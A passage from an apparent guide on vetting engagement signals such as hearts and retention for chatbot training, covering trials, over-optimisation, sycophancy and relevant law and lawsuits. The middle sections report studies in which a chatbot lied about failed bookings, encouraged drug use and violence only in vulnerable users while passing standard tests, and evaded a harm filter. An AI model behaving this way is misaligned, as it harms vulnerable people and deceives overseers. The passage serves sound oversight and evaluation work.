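Meta's experiment with heart reactions is the best published example of such a trial. Han and colleagues trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model using their reward model for hearts, which had learned from a million examples. Every version weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, and only the weight on hearts differed.

| Measure | Hearts at 0 | Hearts at 0.1 | Hearts at 0.3 |
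|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts from live users | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on hostile prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Follow-up questions | baseline | about half | about half |

Users left hearts on about 1,000 of every million messages from the baseline version, so a 28 per cent rise means about 280 extra hearts per million messages. Over the same number of messages, answers containing "bye" would rise from 7,200 to 28,000, or about 74 more for every extra heart. Some of those goodbyes were appropriate, but in one conversation the model kept saying goodbye to someone who was typing gibberish.

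Meta describes the two settings as weights of 10 and 30 per cent, but as shares of the total weight they are 9 and 23 per cent (0.1 ÷ 1.1 and 0.3 ÷ 1.3). Helpfulness kept its weight of 0.7 throughout, but its share fell from 70 to 54 per cent at the higher setting. Some of the loss in helpfulness may therefore be due to dilution, which any other reward of the same weight would also have caused. Meta didn't train a version that could separate dilution from the effect of the hearts.

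Each reward also had its own set of prompts. On the prompts for hearts, an unnecessary goodbye could raise an answer's score, and apparently no helpfulness score offset this. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer already scores well on helpfulness, but they left this for future work.

The reported falls in helpfulness of 4 and 16 per cent mean little, because a reward model's scores have no natural zero. Adding 10 to every score would not change how the model ranks answers, but it would shrink the larger fall to about 2 per cent. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a better idea of the size by converting gaps in score into preference rates. With the larger gap, 0.25, raters would prefer the baseline answer about 56 per cent of the time, and with the smaller, 0.07, about 52 per cent.

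The confidence intervals for hearts are too narrow. Per million messages, they run from 7 to 187 extra hearts at the lower weight and from 187 to 374 at the higher one. Han and colleagues treated every prompt as independent when calculating them, but one person sends many prompts, and someone who likes leaving hearts will leave several. If each user sends m prompts, and the correlation between two prompts from the same user is ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

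With 10 prompts per user and a correlation of 0.05, the interval at the lower weight would run from 11 fewer hearts to 205 more. Even a correlation of 0.02 would make it include zero. The interval at the higher weight would still exclude zero with a factor of 8. Neither interval accounts for differences between training runs, because Meta reports only one model at each weight.

### What an approver should have decided

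An approver should have refused the weight of 0.3, and Han and colleagues also concluded that it went too far. The weight of 0.1 is harder to judge. They thought it struck a healthy balance, and they saw no obvious reward hacking when they read the answers. But the gain in hearts at 0.1 was only 35 per cent of the gain at 0.3, while the increase in goodbyes was 62 per cent of the increase at 0.3, so the lower weight reduced the benefit more than it reduced this side effect.

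The rise in safety violations may be due to chance. Han and colleagues don't report how many prompts they used, and a test needs about 8,500 per version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 11.4 to 12.8 per cent. They also report no test of factual accuracy or sycophancy, although they knew that their reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones.

The right decision at 0.1 was therefore to postpone approval and ask for more work:

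- an analysis of the live test that treats users, not prompts, as the independent units
- a version that rewards hearts only on helpful answers
- a version that replaces the heart reward with a meaningless one of the same weight, to measure dilution
- tests of accuracy and sycophancy on all versions

Restricting the reward to safer topics wouldn't have fixed the proposal. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, so excluding those conversations would have removed much of the gain along with much of the risk.

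### Chai's reward for longer conversations

While Meta tested one signal at several weights, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai, an app for chatting with AI characters, compared different signals. Chai kept the same chatbot and used a reward model to choose which of the chatbot's four replies to show. One reward model predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another whether the user would accept the reply without asking for a different one, and a third whether both would happen. Chai tested each version on a separate group of new users for 30 days.

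| The reward model predicted that the user would | Average conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Rewarding continued conversation lengthened conversations the most and raised retention the least. The margins of error on retention are about 4.5 percentage points, so the gap between the first two rows is unlikely to be due to chance. A request for another reply is a fairly clear sign of dissatisfaction, but people can stop talking for many reasons.

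Chai normally ran the month-long retention test only on reward models that had set a new record for conversation length in a shorter test. If Chai had applied this rule strictly, it would have eliminated the model that predicted requests for another reply, even though that model raised retention twice as much as the one that predicted continued conversation. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) similarly reports that users of Zo, an older Microsoft chatbot, came back less often if they had very long sessions. This is only a correlation, but together with Chai's experiment it is a good reason not to use session length as a quick substitute for retention.

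Response speed can also distort a comparison. Conversations became 3 per cent shorter when Irvine and colleagues delayed each reply by one second, and 6 per cent shorter when they delayed it by two. The versions in a trial should therefore respond equally fast.

Chai didn't measure whether its users were better off. An approver could use these results to choose the better predictor of retention, but not to argue that training on it would benefit users.

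### Manipulation of a vulnerable minority

Average results like Meta's and Chai's can hide harm to a small group. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) looked for such harm with simulated users, since a similar experiment on real people would raise ethical problems. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot to imitate its best-rated answers and avoid its worst-rated ones.

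The simulated users wanted help with personal problems, bookings, risky decisions or political questions. Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted approval for them. It also learned to lie about bookings. The booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see the error and gave better ratings when the chatbot claimed success.

In these first experiments, every user rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then repeated the therapy-style conversations with a mixed population, in which as few as 2 per cent of users were gullible and rewarded harmful encouragement, while the rest rewarded sound advice. The chatbot learned to use background information to distinguish the two groups, and it encouraged harmful behaviour only in the gullible users. This happened even when the background information didn't mention that a user was gullible.

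Standard tests missed the problem. With 2 per cent of users vulnerable, the trained model scored no worse than the original on two published sycophancy tests and a toxicity test. Reading a sample of conversations might also have missed it, because 100 random conversations would include only two vulnerable users on average, and none about 13 per cent of the time. A more direct test is to send the same request twice and change only the description of the user. When the researchers did this, the chatbot gave the two users different advice.

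They also tried two remedies. One was to add standard safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data. This hardly reduced the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so a team relying on those tests would have thought the remedy had worked.

The other remedy was to have a language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the problem, but none of the four variants was clearly best. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot then learned to talk people out of booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter missed this because each remark looked harmless.

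These experiments are evidence that such targeting can happen, but not that it is common, because the researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble and decided how the simulated users would react. They found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, which are still small by current standards. But the mechanism requires only that a few users reward harmful answers and that the model can recognise those users, and a chatbot with memory has a lot of information about its users.

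A few users may also reward bad answers on purpose. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary accounts was enough to spread false information to everyone who used the model. A trial can test for this by planting some ratings that reward a false claim and checking whether the trained model repeats it.

Meta's experience with a real product also supports caution about using such signals directly. After the setback with version 12 of Meta's character model, Nie and colleagues used predictors of user reactions only to filter training examples, not as rewards. Their main reward came from trained annotators, and seven of the eight versions released after launch still increased engagement. Meta could therefore pursue engagement without directly rewarding users' reactions, though it published no matched trial of the two methods.

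### Why more weight can make a model worse

Training on a reward can improve a model up to a point and then make it worse, which researchers call over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton ran the classic experiment on this in 2022. People can't rate every answer in a long training run, so they used a fixed reward model to stand in for people's true judgment. They trained proxy reward models on its ratings, then optimised against the proxies while tracking both the proxy scores and the fixed model's scores.

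The proxy score kept rising. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) summarises the results as showing that the true score at first rose with the square root of the divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. Beyond a certain divergence, it fell.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of how this happens. A model can produce three answers with true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The measured reward is 60 per cent true quality and 40 per cent an irrelevant trait such as flattery, on which the answers score 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. Their rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst answer gets the highest reward.

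Suppose the starting model gives the three answers 49, 50 and 1 per cent of the time. Multiplying each probability by e^(βr) and rescaling, as in the first section, gives these results:

| Strength of optimisation, β | Share of the worst answer | Average measured reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 2% | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| 30 | 4% | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 13% | 0.62 | 0.83 |
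| 200 | 53% | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 300 | 89% | 0.64 | 0.45 |

At first the model mainly replaces the mediocre answer with the good one, so reward and quality rise together. After that, the only way to raise the reward is to give the worst answer more often. Between β = 30 and β = 200, the measured reward rises by only 0.01 while true quality falls by 0.24. A team that watched only the reward would see it almost level off.

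Aouad and colleagues also asked how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. They treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and trained much smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. With M comparisons and a divergence of K, the improvement was roughly proportional to √min(log M, K). Once K exceeds about log M, more optimisation brings no improvement and may do harm. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the maximum improvement by only about 22 per cent.

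That result applies to data that are limited or noisy but come from the right judge. Hearts and thumbs ratings can also be biased, and collecting more of them doesn't remove the bias, so the safe amount of optimisation may be much smaller than the formula gives.

Researchers disagree about how general the rise and fall is. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an imperfect reward need not produce it. For example, a reward that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly. The paper also cites work by Khalaf and colleagues in which true quality can rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

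An approver therefore can't assume that a low weight is safe or that the curve has a peak worth finding. Comparing one version trained with the signal and one trained without it shows only the difference between two points, so the trial needs at least three weights above zero. It also needs a measure of quality that isn't used in training. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) explains that Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation as the gap between the optimised reward model's score and a separate reward model's score. The separate measure must not share the signal's biases, so a team testing hearts shouldn't use thumbs ratings for it.

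### Does sycophancy start with preferences?

Two papers from 2026 question whether training on people's preferences is the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues tested three small open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. They measured whether the models abandoned correct answers under pressure, echoed users' opinions and flattered people who asked for advice.

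Most of the sycophancy was present before the preference stage, in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. After supervised fine-tuning, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92 per cent of its score after the preference stage. On requests for advice, for example, supervised fine-tuning raised the OLMo 3 model's score from 53 to 84 per cent, and the preference stage added only 4 points. Across three models and three tests, the preference stage increased sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points in those four.

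This is good evidence that removing a feedback signal won't by itself produce an honest model, which fits OpenAI's experience with GG, the sycophantic version it restored in April 2025. It is much weaker evidence that adding a signal is harmless. Yang and colleagues studied published training recipes, not a product trained on its own users' reactions. Larger models that had already gone through preference training also wrote part of the supervised fine-tuning data, so some of the sycophancy that appears to start early may have come indirectly from other people's preferences.

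Yang and colleagues also found that the preferred answers activated an internal pattern associated with sycophancy more strongly than the rejected ones in all three model families. So the preference data favoured sycophancy, although the effect on behaviour was inconsistent. The largest increase late in training, 11.7 points on the test of opinions, came during OLMo 3's reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A team should therefore test for sycophancy after every stage, including those that don't reward approval.

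The other paper, Meta's *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), examined three collections of human preferences. It counted agreement as a fault only when the user's claim didn't deserve it. People preferred the more agreeable answer 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one, depending on the collection. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate.

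But the sources in this average differ widely. When users made an invalid claim about morality or their relationships, the gap in favour of the more agreeable answer was 23.4 points in votes from LM Arena. In preferences collected from annotators in five countries to capture diverse values, the gap was −2.3 points, so those annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Of the three sources, the Arena votes are the closest to ChatGPT's side-by-side choices. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on any of these preferences, so their study doesn't show how much of the difference a model would learn.

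They did run a matched training experiment with automated judges. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness, one small model learned from a judge that rewarded the value and another from a judge that rewarded its opposite. The models trained towards the values gave more inappropriate agreement, and the gap grew with training:

| Training steps | Gap in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 points |
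| 250 | 1.07 points |
| 500 | 1.66 points |
| 1,000 | 2.95 points |

The researchers had picked values that seemed likely to reward agreement, whereas 20 values chosen at random had effects in both directions. Still, the effect grew over time, and a team that stopped after 250 steps to save money would have seen about a third of it. Trial runs should therefore last as long as the planned training run.

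Personalisation had a larger effect than this training. Across 14 models, placing a short profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. If the product has memory, the team should test every version with the memory both filled and empty.

### Warmth and accuracy

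Han and colleagues believe that rewarding hearts mainly made the model's tone more cheerful. That change may not be as harmless as an approver might think. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that a warmer tone can make a model less accurate, even when no user feedback is involved. *Nature* published the study in April 2026 as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

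The researchers took 1,617 real conversations, rewrote the AI's replies in a warmer style with the same content, and trained five models on them. They then asked questions about facts, medicine, conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. The warm models made more errors than the originals:

| Question | Extra errors in warm models |
|---|---|
| Asked plainly, average of all tests | 7.4 points |
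| User states a false belief | 11 points |
| User expresses sadness | 11.9 points |

Scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, except for one small model's knowledge score. To check whether retraining itself had caused the errors, the researchers also trained two of the models on cold versions of the same replies. Those models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower to 3 points higher than the originals', so the warm style probably caused the errors.

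Ibrahim and colleagues trained their models on examples rather than by rewarding hearts, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But a reward for hearts also favours warmth, and it doesn't penalise false statements that sound kind. A trial that uses only plain factual questions will miss much of the problem, so the team should repeat each question with a sad user and with a user who believes the wrong answer.

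### A minimum set of runs

The following eight runs are a proposal, since there seems to be no accepted standard. All start from the same model, use the same prompts and last as long as the planned training.

| Run | Weight of the signal | Other planned changes | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | No | That a difference between versions is only chance variation between training runs |
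| 3 | One third of the planned weight | No | That side effects arrive before most of the benefit |
| 4 | Planned weight | No | That the signal alone does harm at the weight requested |
| 5 | Three times the planned weight | No | That a slightly stronger optimisation would tip the model into reward hacking |
| 6 | Planned weight, with the scores shuffled at random | No | That the signal's effect is only dilution of the other rewards |
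| 7 | 0 | Yes | That the other changes cause the problem without the signal |
| 8 | Planned weight | Yes | That the signal is safe alone but harmful in combination |

Runs 1 and 2 differ only in the random numbers used in training. If their rates of flattery are 2 points apart, a rise of 2 points in run 4 is no evidence against the signal. Two runs give only a rough estimate of this variation, so a close result requires more runs.

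Run 8 matters most if the effects of the changes compound. In the earlier example of three training changes, 12 per cent of answers were flattering with none of the changes, 23 per cent with one and 60 per cent with all three. With two, it would be 40 per cent. If the signal is one of the three, it adds 11 points alone but 20 points on top of the other two. The team can compare the signal's effect in combination (run 8 minus run 7) with its effect alone (run 4 minus the average of runs 1 and 2).

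The team should run the same tests on every version, measuring its accuracy with and without an emotional user, how often it agrees with claims it should correct, whether it answers identical requests differently when the user seems more vulnerable, and how well it performs on tasks unrelated to the signal. Performance on unrelated tasks can fall without anyone noticing. A version of Meta's character model scored 66.6 per cent on a programming test, compared with 86 per cent for the Llama model it came from, although nobody can attribute the drop to training on engagement without a matched run that leaves out that signal.

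Someone should also compare how often each version uses particular words, emojis and closing phrases, because nobody would have written a test for "bye" in advance. Nie and colleagues track such features after each stage of training and noticed a sharp rise in emojis in versions 11 and 12.

At the scale of Meta's experiment, eight runs would keep 256 processors busy for 8 to 16 days. That is a reasonable amount of computing for a signal that will shape a product with millions of users, but too much for every minor adjustment. A team that only wants to give an approved signal more weight can reuse recent runs trained without that signal, if nothing else in the training has changed. A new signal based on retention or emotion should get all eight runs.

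## Consent, law and outside scrutiny

A signal can do well in all eight trial runs even if the company has no right to train on it. Suppose a developer wants to use three years of thumbs ratings and the attached conversations from adults and teenagers in Europe, the United States and China. The approver has to find out what the company told these users when it collected the ratings, which laws restrict what the training may aim at, and what the company has said publicly about engagement.

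Some of the relevant laws govern the data, while others govern what the company designs the product to achieve or what the product does to people.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Governs | Names an approver? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Applies since May 2018 | Data | No; the data protection officer only advises |
| EU AI Act, summary of training content | Applies since August 2025; older models have until August 2027 | Data, through disclosure | No |
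| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation | Applies since February 2025 | Design aim and outcome | No |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, published July 2025 | Outcome, for the most severe risks | It assigns responsibility for risks, not for signals |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | In force | Data and public promises | No |
| California's companion chatbot law | In force since January 2026 | Outcome and some product features | No |
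| Washington's and Oregon's chatbot laws | Apply from 1 January 2027 | Design aim, mainly for minors | No |
| China's measures on human-like AI | In force since July 2026 | Data and design aim | No; the provider as a whole is responsible |

### What users agreed to

Under Article 5 of the GDPR, a company may collect personal data only for specified purposes and may not later use it in ways incompatible with them. This principle is called purpose limitation. Under Article 6, every use also needs a legal basis, such as the user's consent or the company's legitimate interests.

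If the developer asked for thumbs ratings "to help us fix errors", training on them may count as a new purpose. The developer would then have to weigh the link between the two purposes, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, the consequences for users and any safeguards. Training a model to make fewer factual errors is closely linked to what the developer told users, but training it to bring people back every day is not, even with the same ratings. A legal clearance should therefore name the purpose as well as the data, and lapse if the purpose changes.

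A company that doesn't ask for consent will usually rely on legitimate interests. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, explained how this applies to AI in *Opinion 28/2024* (December 2024). The company must have a lawful and clearly stated interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that users' interests don't outweigh its own. The balance depends partly on what users could reasonably expect and on safeguards such as an unconditional opt-out before training starts. If a company trains unlawfully, regulators can go as far as ordering it to erase the model.

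Conversations are harder to justify than ratings because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, politics and sex lives. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of such data unless an exception applies, the most obvious being explicit consent. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that the prohibition covers a whole data set if it contains at least one sensitive item and the company collected it in bulk and can't separate the sensitive items from the rest. A thumbs-up is little use for training without the answer it refers to, so the team would have to filter out sensitive conversations first or get explicit consent. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening both rules for AI development. The company's lawyers should confirm the proposal's status before anyone relies on it.

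The United States has no general federal privacy statute. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) instead enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive practices. In *AI (and other) Companies*, a February 2024 post, its staff warned that a company may break the law if it starts using people's data for AI training and tells them only through a quiet, retroactive change to its terms. The post is non-binding guidance, but the FTC has acted on similar grounds. In 2021 it alleged that the photo app Everalbum had misled users about how it used their photos, and it made the company delete face-recognition models built with those photos.

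The approver therefore needs the notice that was in force on the day each rating came in, not just today's version. Suppose the developer collected 10 million ratings at an even rate over three years, but its notice has mentioned training for only the last 14 months. About 3.9 million ratings are clearly usable, and the company should leave out the rest unless the users who gave them agree.

This discards 61 per cent of the team's data. But under Aouad and colleagues' formula for how much improvement a given amount of data can support, cutting 10 million comparisons to 3.9 million lowers the maximum by only about 3 per cent. That figure is a rough guide because thumbs ratings aren't comparisons, but the company would still find it hard to argue that it needs the older data.

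Stricter rules apply to children's data. US law requires parental consent before an online service collects personal data from a child under 13. When the FTC amended its rule in 2025, it said that a service needs separate parental consent to pass this data to another company to train AI. Companies had until April 2026 to comply.

The notice also has to cover human review of conversations. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action from September 2026, in which two ChatGPT users allege that outside firms review conversations without users' consent and that OpenAI therefore misled them about privacy. No court has decided whether the allegations are true. A team that sends rated conversations to annotators, as many teams do when they check a signal, could face the same complaint.

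Data law restricts some uses of feedback much more than others. Training on a conversation uses one person's words, while choosing among finished models by how often users return needs only an average for each model, which is far easier to justify under the GDPR. HH's popularity with test users led to its release, and that way of using feedback is one of the least regulated. Passing a privacy review is therefore not evidence that a signal is safe.

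The EU's public summary of training content has the same gap. Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish this summary using a template that the Commission issued in July 2025. The summary covers every stage of training, including post-training. In the entry on user data, the provider states whether it trained on users' interactions with the model or with its other products, and describes those products in general terms. A provider can answer "yes" without revealing whether it used prompts, thumbs ratings or session length, or how much weight they had. If it used return visits only to choose between candidate models, the entry would not show this.

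### Laws against manipulative design

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It also bans exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

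The ban applies if distorting behaviour is either the system's objective or its effect. This matters for feedback signals because OpenAI did not set out to build a model that flattered users. The Commission recognises in its February 2025 guidelines that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training, for example because manipulation earns good ratings from people. The chatbot in Williams and colleagues' simulations learned them this way. But the harm has to be significant, so excessive praise for a business idea would probably not qualify, while encouraging someone to stop taking their medication might.

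California's Senate Bill 243 applies to companion chatbots, which it defines broadly enough that a general assistant with memory might qualify. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. An earlier draft would have required operators to prevent chatbots from giving users unpredictable rewards that encourage more use. The legislature removed that clause before the governor signed the bill in October 2025, so the law doesn't limit what a company may reward in training.

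Washington and Oregon went further in 2026. Washington's House Bill 2225 prohibits manipulative engagement techniques with minors, including prompting them to come back for emotional support and praising them excessively to foster attachment or prolong use. Oregon's Senate Bill 1546 restricts unpredictable rewards meant to increase minors' use. Both laws take effect within four weeks, so an approver deciding on a signal now should treat them as binding on the resulting model.

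Laws of this kind were written with designers in mind, and it is unclear how they apply to behaviour that a model learns from a reward. If training on hearts makes a model gush over teenagers, the company could argue that nobody designed the praise to prolong use. That defence is plausible if the company had no warning, but it would be difficult to maintain if trial runs had shown the gushing or the team had proposed the signal to raise retention. The "intended purpose" field in the signal register could become evidence of whether the company meant to prolong use. A vague entry would give the approver no reason to accept the signal, though a team may be tempted to write one to avoid creating such evidence.

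For the thumbs ratings in the example, the safest course is to leave minors' reactions out of training. A model trained on adults' approval will still talk to teenagers, so the team should also run its sycophancy tests with simulated teenage users.

China's rules come closest to covering both consent and design goals in one instrument. The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures on human-like AI interaction services in December 2025, and the adopted version took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft barred providers from making it a design goal to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. It also barred them from training on interaction data or sensitive personal information without the user's separate consent, unless another law allowed it. Separate consent means that the user agrees specifically to that use, so a line in the general terms of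 service is not enough. The approver's lawyers should check whether the consent rule in the adopted text covers all interaction data or only the sensitive part, because a thumbs-up is interaction data but is rarely sensitive.

### The duty to put someone in charge

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring an approver. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta refused. For the most capable models, its safety and security chapter requires signatories to decide who oversees the most severe risks, who manages them, who supports and monitors that work, and who assures the board that the process is adequate. Signatories must also give these people enough resources and authority.

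The code requires signatories to always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, which it defines as large-scale or high-stakes distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour. Ordinary flattery may therefore fall below the threshold. A signatory could satisfy the code with a well-staffed risk committee that never sees a proposal to train on heart reactions. Still, a company that has already named people for these roles could add approving signals to their duties without creating a new body.

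In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they handle companion chatbots. It asked how they make money from engagement, use what people say in conversations, test for harm before and after release, and develop and approve characters. The orders are part of a study under section 6(b) of the FTC Act and do not allege wrongdoing. Each company had to describe its approval process to a regulator, which is difficult if it has not settled who makes the decision.

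### The states' suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight states share lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages. The complaints therefore don't count as eight separate confirmations of the facts.

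The states' main allegation is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. They also allege that some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion show that the company was working to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency. The claim most directly relevant to what may enter training is that OpenAI collected and used children's data without proper consent and without adequately checking users' ages.

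Florida had already sued in June. According to ArcaMax, the state alleges that ChatGPT agrees with users to keep them talking, because longer conversations produce more data and make people more likely to buy a subscription. The motive is coherent, but it doesn't establish that any reward in OpenAI's training was based on conversation length. Sycophancy can also come from annotators' preferences or from supervised fine-tuning, as Yang and colleagues found in open models. To decide whether the sycophancy was deliberate or an accident of training, a court would need to see which signals OpenAI considered, what the tests showed and what staff expected to gain.

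Florida has asked a court to stop OpenAI from collecting and processing minors' data without notice, parental consent and a choice to opt out, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. If the court agreed, OpenAI would need a parent's permission before training a model on thumbs ratings from minors in Florida.

In a statement printed in Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI mainly points to protections in the product: parental controls, break reminders and models suited to users' ages. It concedes that no system is perfect and asks for industry-wide rules. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT for Teens in August. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the incidents in the complaints may predate that launch, though the states doubt that the current version is any safer. OpenAI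 doesn't respond in the statement to the claim that it made its models agreeable to increase use.

Texas also sued OpenAI in October, calling its chatbot addictive to children (Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). In November California's attorney general accused the company of deceptive safety claims (Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026)). All of these are allegations, and none of the cases has gone to trial yet.

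The findings so far concern social media. A New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in penalties on Meta under the state's Unfair Practices Act. The state had argued that Meta told the public its platforms were safe for children when it knew they weren't. In August 2026 a judge ordered a further $567 million in relief. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for negligently designing addictive platforms. Newsroom America describes the New Mexico case as the template for the eight suits. Those suits may therefore depend more on whether OpenAI told the truth about its product than on whether the product was defective.

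Under that theory, an approver can check whether a signal would contradict the company's public statements. If the company has said that it doesn't optimise for time spent, approving a signal that rewards long sessions would make that statement false. OpenAI's Model Spec contains a promise of this kind about "non-beneficial time-on-site". Someone should collect the company's public statements on training, engagement and safety, and compare each tier 2 or tier 3 proposal with them. If they conflict, the company has to change the proposal or correct the statement before training begins.

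A company without records can't show that it took care, but lawyers may still advise staff to write less down because a memo warning of flattery would look bad in court. States are already asking for such documents. ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users* describes a subpoena from New York's attorney general covering user engagement, retention and the internal policies that govern OpenAI's models. New York is leading an investigation by 42 states. According to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026), the same coalition wrote to OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Google and xAI in December 2025 to ask for safeguards for vulnerable users, so the other four companies have reason to expect similar requests.

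### What Meta agreed to change

Meta's August 2026 settlement best shows what regulators ask for when they win concessions on engagement. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) report in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that 52 attorneys general reached the agreement less than ten days into a trial in California. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing, so the settlement isn't a finding that its ranking harmed anyone.

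PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) goes through the judgment that the court entered on 26 August. These terms affect ranking or engagement:

- Within four months, teenagers must be able to choose a chronological feed of accounts they follow. Meta must offer the choice within 10 days of identifying a new teen account and repeat it every 90 days, without favouring either answer.
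- Teenagers have a default limit of two hours a day across Meta's platforms. Messaging and videos of at least 22 minutes don't count.
- The apps must interrupt teenagers after 60 and 90 minutes of daily use, and show a notice after any 15 minutes of continuous use.
- Meta must hide the number of likes and reactions from teenagers unless a supervising parent changes the setting.
- Meta may not use data from children under 13 for advertising, marketing or "algorithmic optimisation".

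Only the last of these restricts what an algorithm may learn from, and it depends on the user's age rather than on the signal. It doesn't cover reactions from users aged 13 to 17. Hiding the number of likes doesn't stop Meta from counting them when it ranks posts. A teenager who switches to a chronological feed may also see more posts from untrustworthy sources, as users did in the 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram.

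Critics made much the same complaint about the settlement as a whole. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, a group that is also suing OpenAI, told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement relies on parental controls and doesn't confront default algorithms built to keep children on the platforms. The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta settlement reaches the features not the engine* estimates the cost at about $1.7 billion a year, or roughly ten days of Meta's profit. The objection is fair about ranking, but time limits can have an effect without changing the algorithm. If a teenager can't use the app after two hours, a ranking formula that would keep them there for a third is worth less to Meta.

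The provisions on evidence are more useful to an AI developer than the limits themselves. Meta may redesign the interruptions as it sees fit, but it is presumed to have complied only if it assesses in writing how well they work, considers changes, and records either the changes or its reasons for rejecting them. Here a written record protects the company, so its lawyers have less reason to prefer that nothing be written down. An approver could require the same for signals by asking each signal's owner to report at renewal what side effects the team found, what changes it considered, and why it rejected any of them.

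An independent auditor, acceptable to both Meta and the states, will have access to staff, systems, raw data and internal communications. The auditor can report concerns directly to a committee of attorneys general. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations aren't binding. The states will apparently have to keep the reports confidential. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, pointed out that parents therefore won't be able to judge the results for themselves.

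The agreement covers Facebook and Instagram and doesn't bind chatbot makers. Its tighter limits would start only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept equivalent rules. New competitors would also have to accept them, but the definition of a new competitor excludes products that are mainly AI chatbots.

### Evaluators and auditors

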